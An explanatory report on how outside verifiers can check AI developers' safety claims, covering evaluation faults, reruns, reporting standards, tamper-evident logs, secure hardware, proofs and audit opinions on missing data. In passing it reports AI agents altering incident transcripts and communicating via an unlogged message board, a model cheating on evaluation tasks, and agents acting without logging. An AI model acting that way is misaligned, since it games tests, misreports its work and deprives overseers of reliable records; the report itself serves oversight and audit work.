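| What a reader would have seen | What had happened |
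|---|---|
| A score of 99% on a test of stereotyping, which looked like excellent fairness | The software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer |
| A perfect score on a test of truthfulness | The correct answers always came first, which rewarded any tendency to pick early options |
| Many wrong answers on the same truthfulness test, from an older version of the software | It could read only 44% of the answers and marked the rest wrong |
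| No change at all when the researchers reworded questions about toxic language | The software looked only at the model's 50 likeliest next words, which usually included neither possible answer |

The researchers introduced the last fault themselves while repairing another one. They noticed it only because they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

Faults like these are especially worrying when a low score suggests that a model is safe. If a model gets 70% of questions right but the software can read only 44% of its answers, it will score about 31%. A developer that saw this score on a test of whether its model could help make a weapon would have little reason to investigate.

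Removing faulty tasks from a test can also bias its results. METR reviewed many of the failed runs of an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure was highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs, and not for tasks that the model had passed by mistake. A fairer review would sample both passed and failed runs.

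*Auditing the Audit* is a single small case study of accidental faults, so it can't show how common they are. Li and colleagues propose six checks, such as confirming that an edited question actually reaches the part of the software that scores it. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark they tested could have passed all six checks, because the researchers had not fully implemented two of them. They also want auditors to publish a log of every fault they find, including the wrong result it produced and how much the repair changed that result.

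### Reruns and new questions

If a developer reports only its best run, a rerun corrects for that selection because chance affects the new run independently. For example, if the developer reported 83% for a model whose true average is 80%, a verifier's rerun will score 80% on average. To measure a score near 80% to within 3 points with 95% confidence, the verifier needs answers to about 683 questions (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03²). It needs fewer if it has the model's individual answers from the developer's run, because it can then compare the two runs question by question, which cancels out differences in difficulty between questions.

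If the verifier uses the developer's software, it will reproduce the software's faults. The verifier should therefore read a random sample of the raw answers, both right and wrong, and grade them without seeing the original marks.

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained them further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside experts to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the work, which required equipment and skills that few organizations have. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Reviewers can find weaknesses in a method this way, but they depend on the developer for the results.

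Repeating the developer's test also doesn't help if the model has learned from similar questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to its live leaderboard. But many safety tests are also fixed sets of questions that an AI grades.

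A verifier can guard against this with a held-out test, whose questions the developer has never seen. The verifier needs to show that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which it can do by testing an older model on both sets. If the older model scores the same on both but the new model scores 15 points lower on the held-out set, familiarity probably raised the new model's original score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a higher held-out score is the warning sign, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse or fail the questions it knew about. Each held-out question is fully useful only once, unless the verifier uses a protocol that hides the questions from the developer.

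The developer may also control whether anyone learns the verifier's result. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

### Reporting standards

STREAM turns most of the questions about a score into a checklist of 28 criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. It has to identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the methods the testers used to bring out the ability, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. It also has to explain who or what graded the answers and, if an AI did, whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another AI.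 Finally, it has to disclose whether the developer set the threshold for concern before or after running the test.

If publishing a detail would help someone make a weapon, the developer can give that detail to an independent body and include a statement from that body in its report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the STREAM checklist measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. The checklist has no item for tests that the developer ran but left out, so a report could get full marks on every test it describes and still omit the most worrying one.

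In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a template for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also use it to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored how thoroughly 20 reports on advanced AI systems covered each item, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid.

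These two standards would therefore be most useful for information that reports now leave out, but neither can show that the information is true. A developer that ran a test ten times can still report running it once, though its job logs could reveal the other nine runs.

### METR's list of assertions

Only the company can see some of the facts that affect a test result, so METR asks developers to state them formally. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for GPT-5. METR wrote that the answers increased its confidence that its results were not misleading. It published a summary of OpenAI's assertions when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to key points in the questionnaire from METR's pilot with four AI companies.

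METR did not independently verify the assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assumed they were true. With enough access, a verifier could check some of them.

| OpenAI's assertion | How far a verifier could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model | Partly, by training the model further on the task and seeing whether its score jumps |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning | Largely, from the training code and the rules for rewarding the model |
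| Its abilities fit the trend expected from the increase in training compute | Yes, from compute records and the scores of earlier models |
| Its written reasoning is no harder to monitor than METR would assume | Partly, by planting known examples of misbehaviour and counting how many a monitor catches |
| OpenAI doesn't rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | Largely, from permission settings and logs of what the model did |
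| OpenAI has shared every method it knows of that drastically improves performance | Only partly, by comparing METR's scores with the best internal ones and interviewing staff |
| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's main results | It could disprove this with one contrary result, but could not prove it |

The easiest assertions to check concern code, settings or numbers that the company has already recorded. Claims that nobody at the company knows of something are the hardest, because a verifier would have to search everyone's work to confirm them. These claims also deal most directly with the company's selection of data, since an unreported test with a worrying result would be evidence that contradicts METR's findings.

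A verifier can make such a claim easier to disprove by asking who answered, which teams they consulted and which internal results they looked at. OpenAI took five days to answer the most critical parts of the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the person who answered had asked only the team that ran the published tests, an honest answer could still have missed another team's contrary result.

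## Records that reveal later changes

A developer that learns what a verifier wants to know can alter its records before handing them over. The verifier can detect such changes if the developer had to commit to a fixed version of the records beforehand. Cryptography and secure hardware both offer ways to do this, often without revealing the records.

### From a single hash to a tree

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash. The common function SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

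A developer can therefore commit to a dataset by giving the verifier its hash. When the developer later hands over the data, the verifier hashes them and checks that the two hashes match. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that the developer can't later present different data, and hiding, so that the verifier learns nothing about the data in the meantime. A plain hash doesn't always hide the data. If a developer hashed an incident count between 0 and 1,000, the verifier could hash all 1,001 possible counts and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the data before hashing and reveals it when handing over the data.

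Logs keep growing, so one hash isn't enough. In a hash chain, the developer hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes, removes or reorders an old entry in a hash chain, every later hash changes, so anyone who kept the latest hash can detect the alteration. But to check that an old entry belongs to the chain, the verifier has to work through every entry after it.

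A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. Suppose a log has eight entries. The developer hashes each entry, then combines the eight hashes in pairs to get four, then two, then a single hash called the root. The developer deposits only the root. To prove later that entry 3 belongs to the log, it supplies the entry and three hashes.

| Step | What the developer supplies | What the verifier computes |
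|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 3 | Hash of entry 3 |
| 2 | Hash of entry 4 | Hash for entries 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Hash for entries 1 and 2 | Hash for entries 1 to 4 |
| 4 | Hash for entries 5 to 8 | Root |

If the result matches the lodged root, entry 3 was in that position when the developer lodged the root. The verifier doesn't need to see the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes.

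A lodged root can also fix a dataset before the verifier draws a random sample from it.

### Why an outsider must hold the commitment

A hash chain that stays on the developer's own servers offers little protection against the developer, which can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people who rely on such a log still have to trust its operator. The developer therefore has to send each new hash or root to an outsider, such as a regulator or a public register. If it does this once a day at midnight, it can rewrite that day's entries until then. Sending them hourly would reduce the window to an hour.

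A dishonest developer could also keep two versions of a log and give the root of one to a regulator and the root of the other to an auditor. Each version would pass its recipient's checks. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, faces the same risk. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a defence in which several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

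The technique requires little enough computation for wide use. Certificate Transparency covers billions of certificates, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system for AI agents designed to add less than a millisecond per event. At that rate, recording all 1.2 million entries that METR received from the OpenAI agents' message board would have taken less than 20 minutes of processing.

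Agents also altered some of the transcripts from that incident. A hash lodged before the changes would expose them, but it couldn't restore the original entries. An outsider would need a copy of the log itself to recover those.

### Chips that sign what they ran

Lodging a test score proves only that the developer had settled on that score by a certain date. To show that a real test produced it, the developer can run the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The hardware then signs a statement of what it ran, called a *hardware attestation*.

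Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Attestable Audits*. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test software and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The sealed environment runs the test, signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, software and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. Customers can later get a signed statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the tested model.

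The prototype ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens in the sealed environment cost $5.80, which was 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same number of ordinary processor cores and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times for the second comparison, but that ratio matches the cost of ordinary processors without the sealed environment relative to the graphics chip. The sealed environment was also about 110 times slower than the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with their own sealed environments could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

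The signed statement proves that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test. The verifier still has to trust the hardware's supplier, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found attacks on several such environments. Repeating the test on different suppliers' hardware would reduce dependence on any one supplier, but a single broken system could then leak the model or the questions.

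The design also doesn't prevent a developer that controls the machine's connection from blocking a bad result before it reaches the public log and then trying again. But the auditor has to load the questions for each run, so it can count the runs and treat any without a logged result as failures.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies such proofs to test results. The developer proves that it has a model that gets the stated score, while keeping the weights secret. A hash of the weights lets customers check that the same model is answering them. The proof does reveal the model's general architecture.

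The verifier relies on mathematics instead of a hardware supplier, but the proof takes much more computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower.

A valid proof can also be misleading. Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer who knew the test questions in advance could prove accuracy above 99% for a model that got less than 30% right on new questions of the same kind. The proof was correct but covered only the test questions. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

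Their remedy is to change the order of events. The developer commits to its model, the auditor then draws new questions at random, and only after that does the developer prove its score. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and, to allow for chance, passes any model whose error rate on n new questions is at most t + δ. The probability of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ is then no more than:

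2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and a δ of 2 percentage points, this is less than 0.1%. An auditor aiming for a 5% error rate would pass a model that got up to 7% of the questions wrong, and could be confident that its true error rate was no higher than 9%. Halving δ to 1 point would take 40,000 questions, and the proof typically takes more computation as the number of questions rises.

The guarantee applies only to questions like those the auditor draws, so the auditor's questions have to resemble real use. Luck and colleagues also worked mainly with decision trees, which are far simpler than language models.

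### Hiding which answers count

In an oblivious audit, the company doesn't find out which of its answers the auditor checks, even afterwards. Godinot and colleagues designed their version to deal with companies that give auditors better answers than they give customers. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the company answers them all and commits to its answers. The auditor then collects a random subset of the answers using private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the company runs a calculation over its whole list of answers, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.

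If an audit's 400 questions are drawn at random from 2,000 candidates, a company has to change 10 answers to reduce the gap in treatment between two equal-sized groups by one percentage point across the full set, compared with two answers in an ordinary audit. It still has only about a 50% chance of passing, because the gap may be larger in the subset than in the full set. Changing more answers improves its chances, but the auditor may already know some of the true answers and notice the changes.

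Godinot and colleagues prove that a company can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing this many answers:

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

Here d is the true gap between the groups, ε is the largest gap the auditor allows, and n and N are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit and in the candidate set. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass the audit, but a company might pass with fewer, so the guarantee is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

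In a calculation using data on reoffending, hiding half of a racial gap took 39 changes in an ordinary audit and 156 in an oblivious one. An auditor who already knew 50 of the true answers would catch the company 68% of the time in the ordinary audit and 90% of the time in the oblivious one. But the 156 changes would remove the whole gap from the candidate set. If the company removed only half of it and accepted roughly even odds of passing, the auditor would catch it about 68% of the time, as in the ordinary audit. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, the detection rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

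Retrieving an answer took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kilobyte list and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. These times exclude the set-up and the work of answering every candidate question. The auditor must still trust that the candidates resemble real use. The company knows the full list, so it could treat all the candidate questions better than its customers' questions.

A verifier might also be able to use private retrieval on a developer's logs. The developer's staff would then not learn from the verifier's requests what it was looking for.

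### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, first published in September 2026, is a way to report how far a verifier can rely on records like these. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system they check, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 if the auditor ran the developer's own model on what the agent reported about itself.

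| Evidence grade | Type of record | Tampering it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | The provider's ordinary logs | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses | Also changes by the operator or provider after the record is fixed |
| 3 | Records from hardware that attests to what it ran | Also records that the provider invented before fixing them |

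The evidence gets the grade of the weakest record that the conclusion depends on. If the developer won't disclose which components its system uses, the second grade can't be higher than 1.

Even a grade-3 record may cover only part of what happened, as when a tool stops reading a web page at its size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to have a statement of scope, under the rule that "unknown scope is not coverage". They credit the idea to an October response by Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn. The auditor reports what share of the important records have such a statement. This share is separate from the grade, because hardware can attest to a record that is incomplete, and completeness doesn't prevent tampering.

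The grades haven't been tested on real audits. In the protocol's mathematical model, an internal team that used ordinary logs and the same family of AI model as the agent would catch and report about 6% of the faults the agent missed in two of four categories, and none in the other two. The 6% depends on inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose themselves, and it ranged from 2% to 16% when they varied those inputs. Moving from evidence grade 2 to 3 made no difference until Ghanem and Al-Bander added a fifth category for records invented before they were fixed in place.

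### Events that never reached the log

Hashes, signatures and attestations can show that nobody changed a record after it was fixed, but not that every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two permitted emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission but logs only the first two. The log, its signatures and the hashes given to an outside party are identical in both cases, so the verifier can't determine which history is true by any test of them.

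A second record can reveal activity missing from a signed log. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the verifier has to investigate.

Most AI agents don't have a second record by default. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents. In all of them, only the harness, the program that drives the agent, wrote the record. When the researchers altered records, the best of their human and AI readers noticed only half of the changes. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the harness's log revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

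### Habits that narrow the gap

Automatic logging helps most at points that an agent can't avoid. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at five such points: model calls, tool uses, messages to other agents, memory writes, and handoffs of work to another agent. Engineers then don't have to decide whether each event is worth recording, and the agent can't skip recording it.

Each recorder also numbers its entries, so a missing one leaves a visible gap. The recorder has to assign the numbers before anyone at the developer can remove entries. Dropping the newest entries leaves no gap, so the recorder should send the outsider its latest number with each hash. Numbering can't reveal messages missing from channels without a recorder, which could include an improvised message board like the one OpenAI's agents used.

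An outside copy protects against deletion as well as alteration. If a developer deletes its logs, a lodged hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but only if someone has kept a copy. Zhao recommends that a second party, such as the operator of a gateway, keep its own record of every important kind of action and regularly compare it with the agent's log. To protect privacy, that record should contain only the details needed for the comparison.

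The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. It doesn't require the logs to reveal tampering, and it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A developer could therefore meet the logging requirement with a single log that it writes, stores and can edit.

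## Wording a conclusion when data are missing

Even a verifier that traces records, reruns tests and holds hashes of the logs will usually lack some evidence, but it must still write a conclusion that an insurer or a regulator can rely on. Statistics can show how much the missing records could change the result, and financial auditors have standard wording for what remains uncertain.

### Worst-case bounds

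Let c be the share of the full record that the developer supplied, p the rate of harmful records in that share, and q the unknown rate in the rest. The rate in the full record is cp + (1 − c)q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate must lie between:

cp and cp + (1 − c)

Economists call these limits worst-case bounds because they give the widest range that fits the data, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. The width of that range equals the share of the data that is missing.

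| Share supplied | Harmful rate in it | Lowest possible overall rate | Highest possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 73% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 5.1% |

The first transcripts OpenAI gave METR covered roughly 30% of the messages about the Hugging Face attack. If a verifier read every record in a dataset that was 30% complete and found 10% harmful, the overall rate could still be anywhere from 3% to 73%. If the dataset were 95% complete, a verifier who read 400 random records and found 10% harmful could put the overall rate between 6.7% and 17.3%, after allowing for sampling error. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that reading more of the supplied records wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from missing data, because the same share would still be missing.

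The last row of the table shows that 95% completeness may not be enough when harm is rare. The upper bound is about 50 times the observed rate, and lowering it to 0.2% would require a dataset that is 99.9% complete.

Some statisticians find these bounds too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that William Cochran tried them on surveys in the 1950s but gave them up because the results were often very conservative. But even wide bounds can settle some questions. If a developer had promised a harmful rate below 2%, the lower bound of 3% would prove that it broke the promise, whatever the missing 70% contained.

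### Assumptions that narrow the range

The strongest common assumption is that data are missing at random, which means that whether a record is missing has nothing to do with what it shows. Then q equals p, and the overall rate is 10%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. The assumption also rules out selection bias, which is usually the verifier's concern. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

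A verifier can instead assume a limit on how far q differs from p, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a bounded-variation assumption. The verifier can then vary that limit to see when the conclusion changes, which is called sensitivity analysis.

| Assumed harmful rate in the missing records | Overall rate if 30% is supplied | Overall rate if 95% is supplied |
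|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 9.75% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 100% | 73% | 14.5% |

Suppose the developer claims that the overall rate is no higher than 12%. If the verifier has 95% of the records, the claim is false only if more than half of the missing records are harmful, but if it has 30%, slightly under 13% of the missing records would be enough. The verifier can publish these tipping points and let readers judge how plausible they are.

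Knowing why records are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a survey of HIV in Malawi, in which test results were missing for different reasons. Suppose a disk failure destroyed 40% of a developer's records and the developer withheld another 30%. If the failure had nothing to do with what the disk contained, the verifier can assume that the lost records resemble the supplied ones, but can assume nothing about the withheld ones. The range then shrinks from 3–73% to 7–37%. The verifier would need to check the disk failure against maintenance records, because the developer has a reason to blame a disk for records it withheld.

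Comparing groups that should have the same rate can narrow the range of possible rates and test the assumption that the groups share one. If a developer assigns runs to two servers at random, and the bounds are 18% to 28% for one and 4% to 24% for the other, the common rate must be between 18% and 24%. If the ranges didn't overlap, the assumption of a common rate would be false.

Recovering a random sample of the missing records usually helps most. Suppose the verifier has 30% of the records, obtains a random sample of 60 missing records, and finds 9 harmful. The harmful rate among the missing records is then probably between 7% and 27%, which puts the overall rate between about 8% and 22%.

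METR (2026) faced a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them left several informative long tasks with no data, and the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR instead drew a conclusion that didn't depend on how it treated the cheating. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

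### The four audit opinions

Financial auditors give an unmodified, or clean, opinion if they have enough evidence that the accounts contain no material error, meaning one large enough to affect readers' decisions. Otherwise, *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* gives them three choices.

| What the auditor found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
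| The evidence is insufficient | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to specific items, if it affects a substantial part of the accounts, or if readers can't understand the accounts without knowing about it. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are misleading as a whole, while a disclaimer means that the auditor can't tell whether they are. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) keeps the same choices for financial years starting on or after 15 December 2026.

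In a qualified opinion, "except for the effects of" means the auditor found an error, and "except for the possible effects of" means evidence was missing. Under the standard, "subject to" is too weak to use. When evidence is missing, auditors must explain why they couldn't get it. If they disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole, they can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer.

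### Reasonable and limited assurance

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) describes two levels of assurance for work other than audits of accounts. For reasonable assurance, the verifier reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, such as "the list of incidents is complete in all material respects". For limited assurance, the verifier does less work and reports only whether anything it found gave it reason to believe that the list is materially wrong. The verifier must also tell readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

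Reasonable assurance still isn't certainty, partly because verifiers test samples and rely on judgement. The standard doesn't attach a percentage to either level.

Brundage and colleagues use similar wording in a sample conclusion for the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels. In it, an auditor with three weeks of query access "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader could easily mistake that for proof that the system can't, so the conclusion is useful only if the auditor also describes how thoroughly it searched.

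A verifier can give different levels of assurance on different questions. For example, it might offer reasonable assurance that the supplied records are accurate but only limited assurance that they are complete.

### An audit with a missing month

Suppose a developer claims that its agents broke a permission rule in less than 1% of their runs over a year. Its launch program lists 1.2 million runs, or 100,000 a month. The developer supplies transcripts for every month except August, whose logs it has lost. The verifier reads a random sample of 10,000 supplied transcripts and finds violations in 40, or 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%.

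The verifier also picks 1,000 agent sessions at random from the cloud provider's records for the other 11 months and finds a transcript for each. If the provider's records cover all kinds of runs equally well, this means that no more than about 0.3% of those months' transcripts are missing. Even if every run with a missing transcript broke a rule, the rate of rule-breaking for the 11 months would be no higher than about 0.84%.

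The lost month matters much more. If every run in August broke a rule, the rate for the year would be about 9%. The claim would be false if August's rate were about 7.6%, which is 19 times the rate in the sample. If the other months were at the top of their range, an August rate of just under 3% would be enough. The right opinion depends on what else the verifier knows.

| Further evidence | Opinion |
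|---|---|
| An outside gateway recorded the agents' actions in August, and the verifier can check those records instead | Unmodified |
| Nothing suggests that August was unusual, but no other record of it exists | Qualified |
| In August, the developer first ran a new model that caused most of the year's known incidents | Disclaimer |
| The sample from the other 11 months has a violation rate of 1.5% | Adverse |

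In the last case, the claim fails whatever the missing logs contain. Even with no violations in August, the rate for the year would be about 1.4%.

The choice also depends on the claim. If the developer had claimed that no agent copied a model's weights during the year, a single run in August could make the claim false, so the verifier would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

If missing evidence could have a material effect, the IAASB requires a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer for both limited and reasonable assurance, so the verifier can't avoid one by offering only limited assurance. The developer might propose removing August from the audit's scope. The verifier could then give a clean opinion on the other 11 months, but it should name the missing month in the same sentence, or readers will assume the opinion covers the whole year.

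### A model statement

For the qualified case, the verifier could publish:

> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the missing August logs, the developer's claim that its agents broke a permission rule in less than 1% of runs between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026 is correct in all material respects. The developer supplied a transcript of every run on its launch program's list, except those in August. We reran this selection and got the same records. After the developer lodged a hash of the dataset, we drew 10,000 transcripts at random and found violations in 0.4%. We also looked in the dataset for 1,000 sessions from the cloud provider's records for the other 11 months and found them all. The dataset covers about 92% of the year's runs, and the claim could be false if the rate in August was as high as 3%. We rely on the developer's attestation that a storage fault destroyed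 the August logs. The developer refused to let us interview the engineer who reported the fault, and gave no reason. It redacted only the names of two internal tools from this report.

METR included most of these elements in its report on the Hugging Face attack. The statement about redactions is on the cover, but the measured completeness of the transcripts appears more than 20 pages later, and many readers won't get that far. A short statement at the front covering both would make them easy to find. Audit Cards could supply further details, such as who paid the auditors.

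Readers learn more from a list of what the developer removed than from an assurance that nothing important is missing. In an online comment on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR author, listed the redacted material: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions.

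Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list its assumptions and to lapse if one stops being true. In the example, the conclusion might lapse if the developer found a backup of the August logs.

A statement like this would be especially useful in Illinois. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and explain each deviation. A missing month of data might hide a deviation but isn't necessarily one. The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which probably allow a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. If the developer could redact the description of what was missing, the state might never learn of the gap.

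### How a regulator should treat refusal

A regulator could treat the refused interview in the example as a gap in the evidence, as grounds for an adverse inference, or as a breach of the law.

When a company's management refuses to provide evidence, financial auditors mainly treat the refusal as a gap in the evidence. Under the international standard, they ask management to lift the restriction, tell the board if it won't, and look for other evidence. If they can't find enough, they qualify their opinion, withdraw from the audit, or disclaim an opinion. The case for this is that a refusal doesn't show what the missing evidence contains. An AI developer may be protecting an employee's privacy or a security secret, and an auditor who assumed the worst could publish something false. But if a developer knows that some of its logs would lead to an adverse opinion, it gains by withholding them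 and accepting a disclaimer. The standard partly allows for this by warning that a restriction may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk.

A regulator draws an adverse inference when it assumes that withheld evidence is unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues favour this response to unjustified refusals and cite the international auditing standard as a precedent, but that standard never requires auditors to give an adverse opinion because of a refusal alone. The argument for adverse inference, as in Milgrom's theory of disclosure, is that a developer with good records has every reason to show them if the regulator treats silence as a bad sign.

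An adverse inference is fair only if the records exist and the developer can produce them. Otherwise, a verifier could demand something impossible and treat the failure as proof of guilt. The developer also needs a chance to justify its refusal to a neutral party, which could inspect sensitive records itself. The inference should also be modest. A regulator could reasonably treat the 1% claim as unproven and refuse any permission that depended on it, but could not reasonably assume that every run in August broke a rule.

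Treating refusal as a breach avoids guessing what the records contain. Latham & Watkins explain that Illinois requires the developer to give its auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Refusing access would therefore arguably break the law even if the materials were harmless. A regulator could impose a fine for each day of delay, as California's utilities commission did with Cruise. This approach works only where the law gives a right of access, which the White House accord doesn't. The developer can also dispute what is "reasonably necessary", or decide that it would rather pay the fine than disclose the records. Fining the developer also doesn't establish what happened in August.

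A regulator with legal powers can combine these responses. The auditor would report the gap without guessing, and the regulator would penalize the refusal and treat the claim as unproven until the developer supplied the evidence. The regulator would also need rules for lost records, because if refusing to hand over logs brings a fine but losing them brings only a qualified opinion, a developer with bad logs has a reason to lose them. DLA Piper notes that Illinois developers must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. A similar duty to keep logs would make losing a month of them a possible breach too.
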